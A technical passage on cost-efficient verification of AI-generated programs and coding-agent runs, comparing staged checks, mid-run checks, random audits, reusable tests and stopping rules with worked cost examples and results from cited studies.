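A verifier can run cheap checks first and stop if one fails. Suppose a $2 check installs a bookkeeping program and imports the same statement twice, and four of eight programs fail it. Running a $50 check on only the remaining four brings the total to $216, while running the $50 check on all eight would cost $400. When a program must pass two checks, the verifier should start with the one that has the lower price divided by its chance of rejecting the program. This works out to $4 for a $2 check that rejects half the programs and about $71 for a $50 check that rejects 70%.

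*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) tested a related idea on mathematics problems. Gates that take little compute reduced the average number of verifier calls from 64.0 to 58.0 and raised accuracy from 45.0% to 47.6%. The full method, which also learned where to use the remaining calls, needed 44.8 calls and reached 55.2%.

A mistaken rejection at the low-compute stage is final. For example, a test that requires a function called `post_entry` would discard sound programs that use another name before the verifying agent could correct the mistake. Stopping at the first failure also reveals too little for partial credit, because the rest of the work goes unchecked. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) instead uses low-compute scores to decide which candidates should get a compute-intensive final check and when to generate more. But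 it assumes that the final check is always right, and an agentic verifier is sometimes wrong.

#### Checks at intermediate points

A check during the run can stop a failing attempt early. Suppose a $2 check after three hours ends half of the attempts that would have failed and 10% of those that would have succeeded. The remaining five hours would cost $25, so the check saves an average of $7.50 per attempt after its own cost. The share of attempts that produce a sound program falls from 30% to 27%, but the generation cost per sound program falls from $133 to about $120. The saving is modest because the check also ends some good attempts.

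Checks can also guide the generator. Zou and colleagues had a coding agent propose several next actions at some steps, and a verifier chose among them. With a share c of steps checked and n candidates at each, the cost is approximately:

cost = (1 − z) × {x[1 + αc(n − 1)] + y[1 + c(n − 1)] + c(x + βy)} + gate

Here x and y are the normal costs of the agent's input and output, and z is the fraction by which better choices shorten the run. Cached input costs a fraction α of the normal input price, β is the ratio of the verifier's output cost to the agent's, and the gate is the cost of deciding which steps to check. Suppose input makes up 80% of the normal cost, cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, there are three candidates, the verifier writes as much as the agent, and the run doesn't get shorter. Checking every step then costs 2.56 times as much as checking none, while checking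 4% of steps costs 1.06 times as much, plus the gate.

MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without verification. When it checked its own actions at every step, it solved 75.3% at 3.35 times the cost. A trained verifier with four billion parameters, which intervened at 3.4% of steps, raised the rate to 77.2% at 1.09 times the cost, excluding the verifier's own computation. The gain of 1.7 points is not much larger than the variation between runs, but a second model gained about the same amount, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

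Choosing the right steps to check mattered more than checking often. In a preliminary test by Zou and colleagues, checking only the steps where the agent was finishing its work did slightly better than checking every step, while checking at regular intervals did not bring the same benefit. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also found that, on hard mathematics problems, less frequent checks often gave better results at medium and high budgets.

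Checks during the run don't replace the final check. An unfinished bookkeeping program may fail a test that it would have passed an hour later, and two features that work separately may fail together. A generator that receives the verifier's advice throughout the run also has more chances to learn what the verifier misses.

#### Random deep audits and reusable tests

Developers can also run the $5 check on every program and the $50 check on a random 10%, for an average of $10 per program. They can use the $50 checks to estimate how often the $5 check is wrong, but only the programs that get both checks have their verdicts corrected. The estimate is also rough. If the $50 check finds faults in 10 of 50 programs that passed the $5 check, the true share of faulty programs among all those that passed could be from about 11% to 33%.

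With reusable tests, the developer pays for the investigation once. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system in which an agent writes a verifier program for each task. For 58 tasks, the system used 97.0 million input tokens and 2.5 million output tokens, or about 1.7 million and 43,000 per task, and over 90% of the input came from a cache. Spread over 100 rollouts of the same task, that is about 17,000 input tokens per rollout. But the program is a fixed grader, with the weaknesses described earlier. As a compromise, the developer can first run saved commands that have exposed real faults, then let an agent investigate whatever passes. If the bookkeeping programs being tested use different commands, each script would need a small adapter.

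The Qwen team also runs a one-time check on the training tasks themselves. In *The Verification Horizon*, an agent judges whether a task's tests match its instructions. Its F1 score was 75.0 out of 100 with three votes from one model and 78.4 with five. Three votes with worked examples and the reference fix reached 81.2, so better evidence helped more than two extra votes.

#### Stopping when further checks would change little

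Longer investigations do not always give better verdicts. Dockerless's ranking accuracy, the chance that it scores a correct patch above a faulty one, rose from 78.3% with no verification questions to 81.0% with four, but was 79.6% with six and 80.3% with eight. Zeng and colleagues suggest that additional questions often bring in redundant or misleading evidence, and they limit the verifier to two to four questions.

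VeriHarness's disagreement resolver prefers the check with the largest expected information gain, which is the entropy of its current belief minus the entropy it expects after seeing the result. If it considers the two revenue figures in the earlier example equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 nats, and finding out which report is final removes all of it. Zhang and colleagues have the model judge the gain without calculating it. The resolver decides when to stop, and does so when further checks seem unlikely to change the outcome.

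For a pass/fail decision, a proven fault that is serious enough to reject the program ends the investigation. If the verifier has found no such fault, another check is worth its price when:

chance that it finds a serious fault × loss from accepting that fault > price of the check

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a serious fault remains in the bookkeeping program, the next check would find it one time in five, and accepting the program with that fault would cost $500. The check is then worth up to $10. Importing a second statement would cost much less than that and is worth doing, but testing a year-end closing with 100,000 transactions would cost $20 and is not.

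The first number is the weak point because the verifier has to estimate the chance of a fault it has not identified. A verifier that stops before the step with the error, as VeriHarness's consensus challenger often did, would judge further checks unnecessary. A developer can measure this problem by making the verifier continue past its stopping point on a random sample of programs and counting how often the verdict changes.
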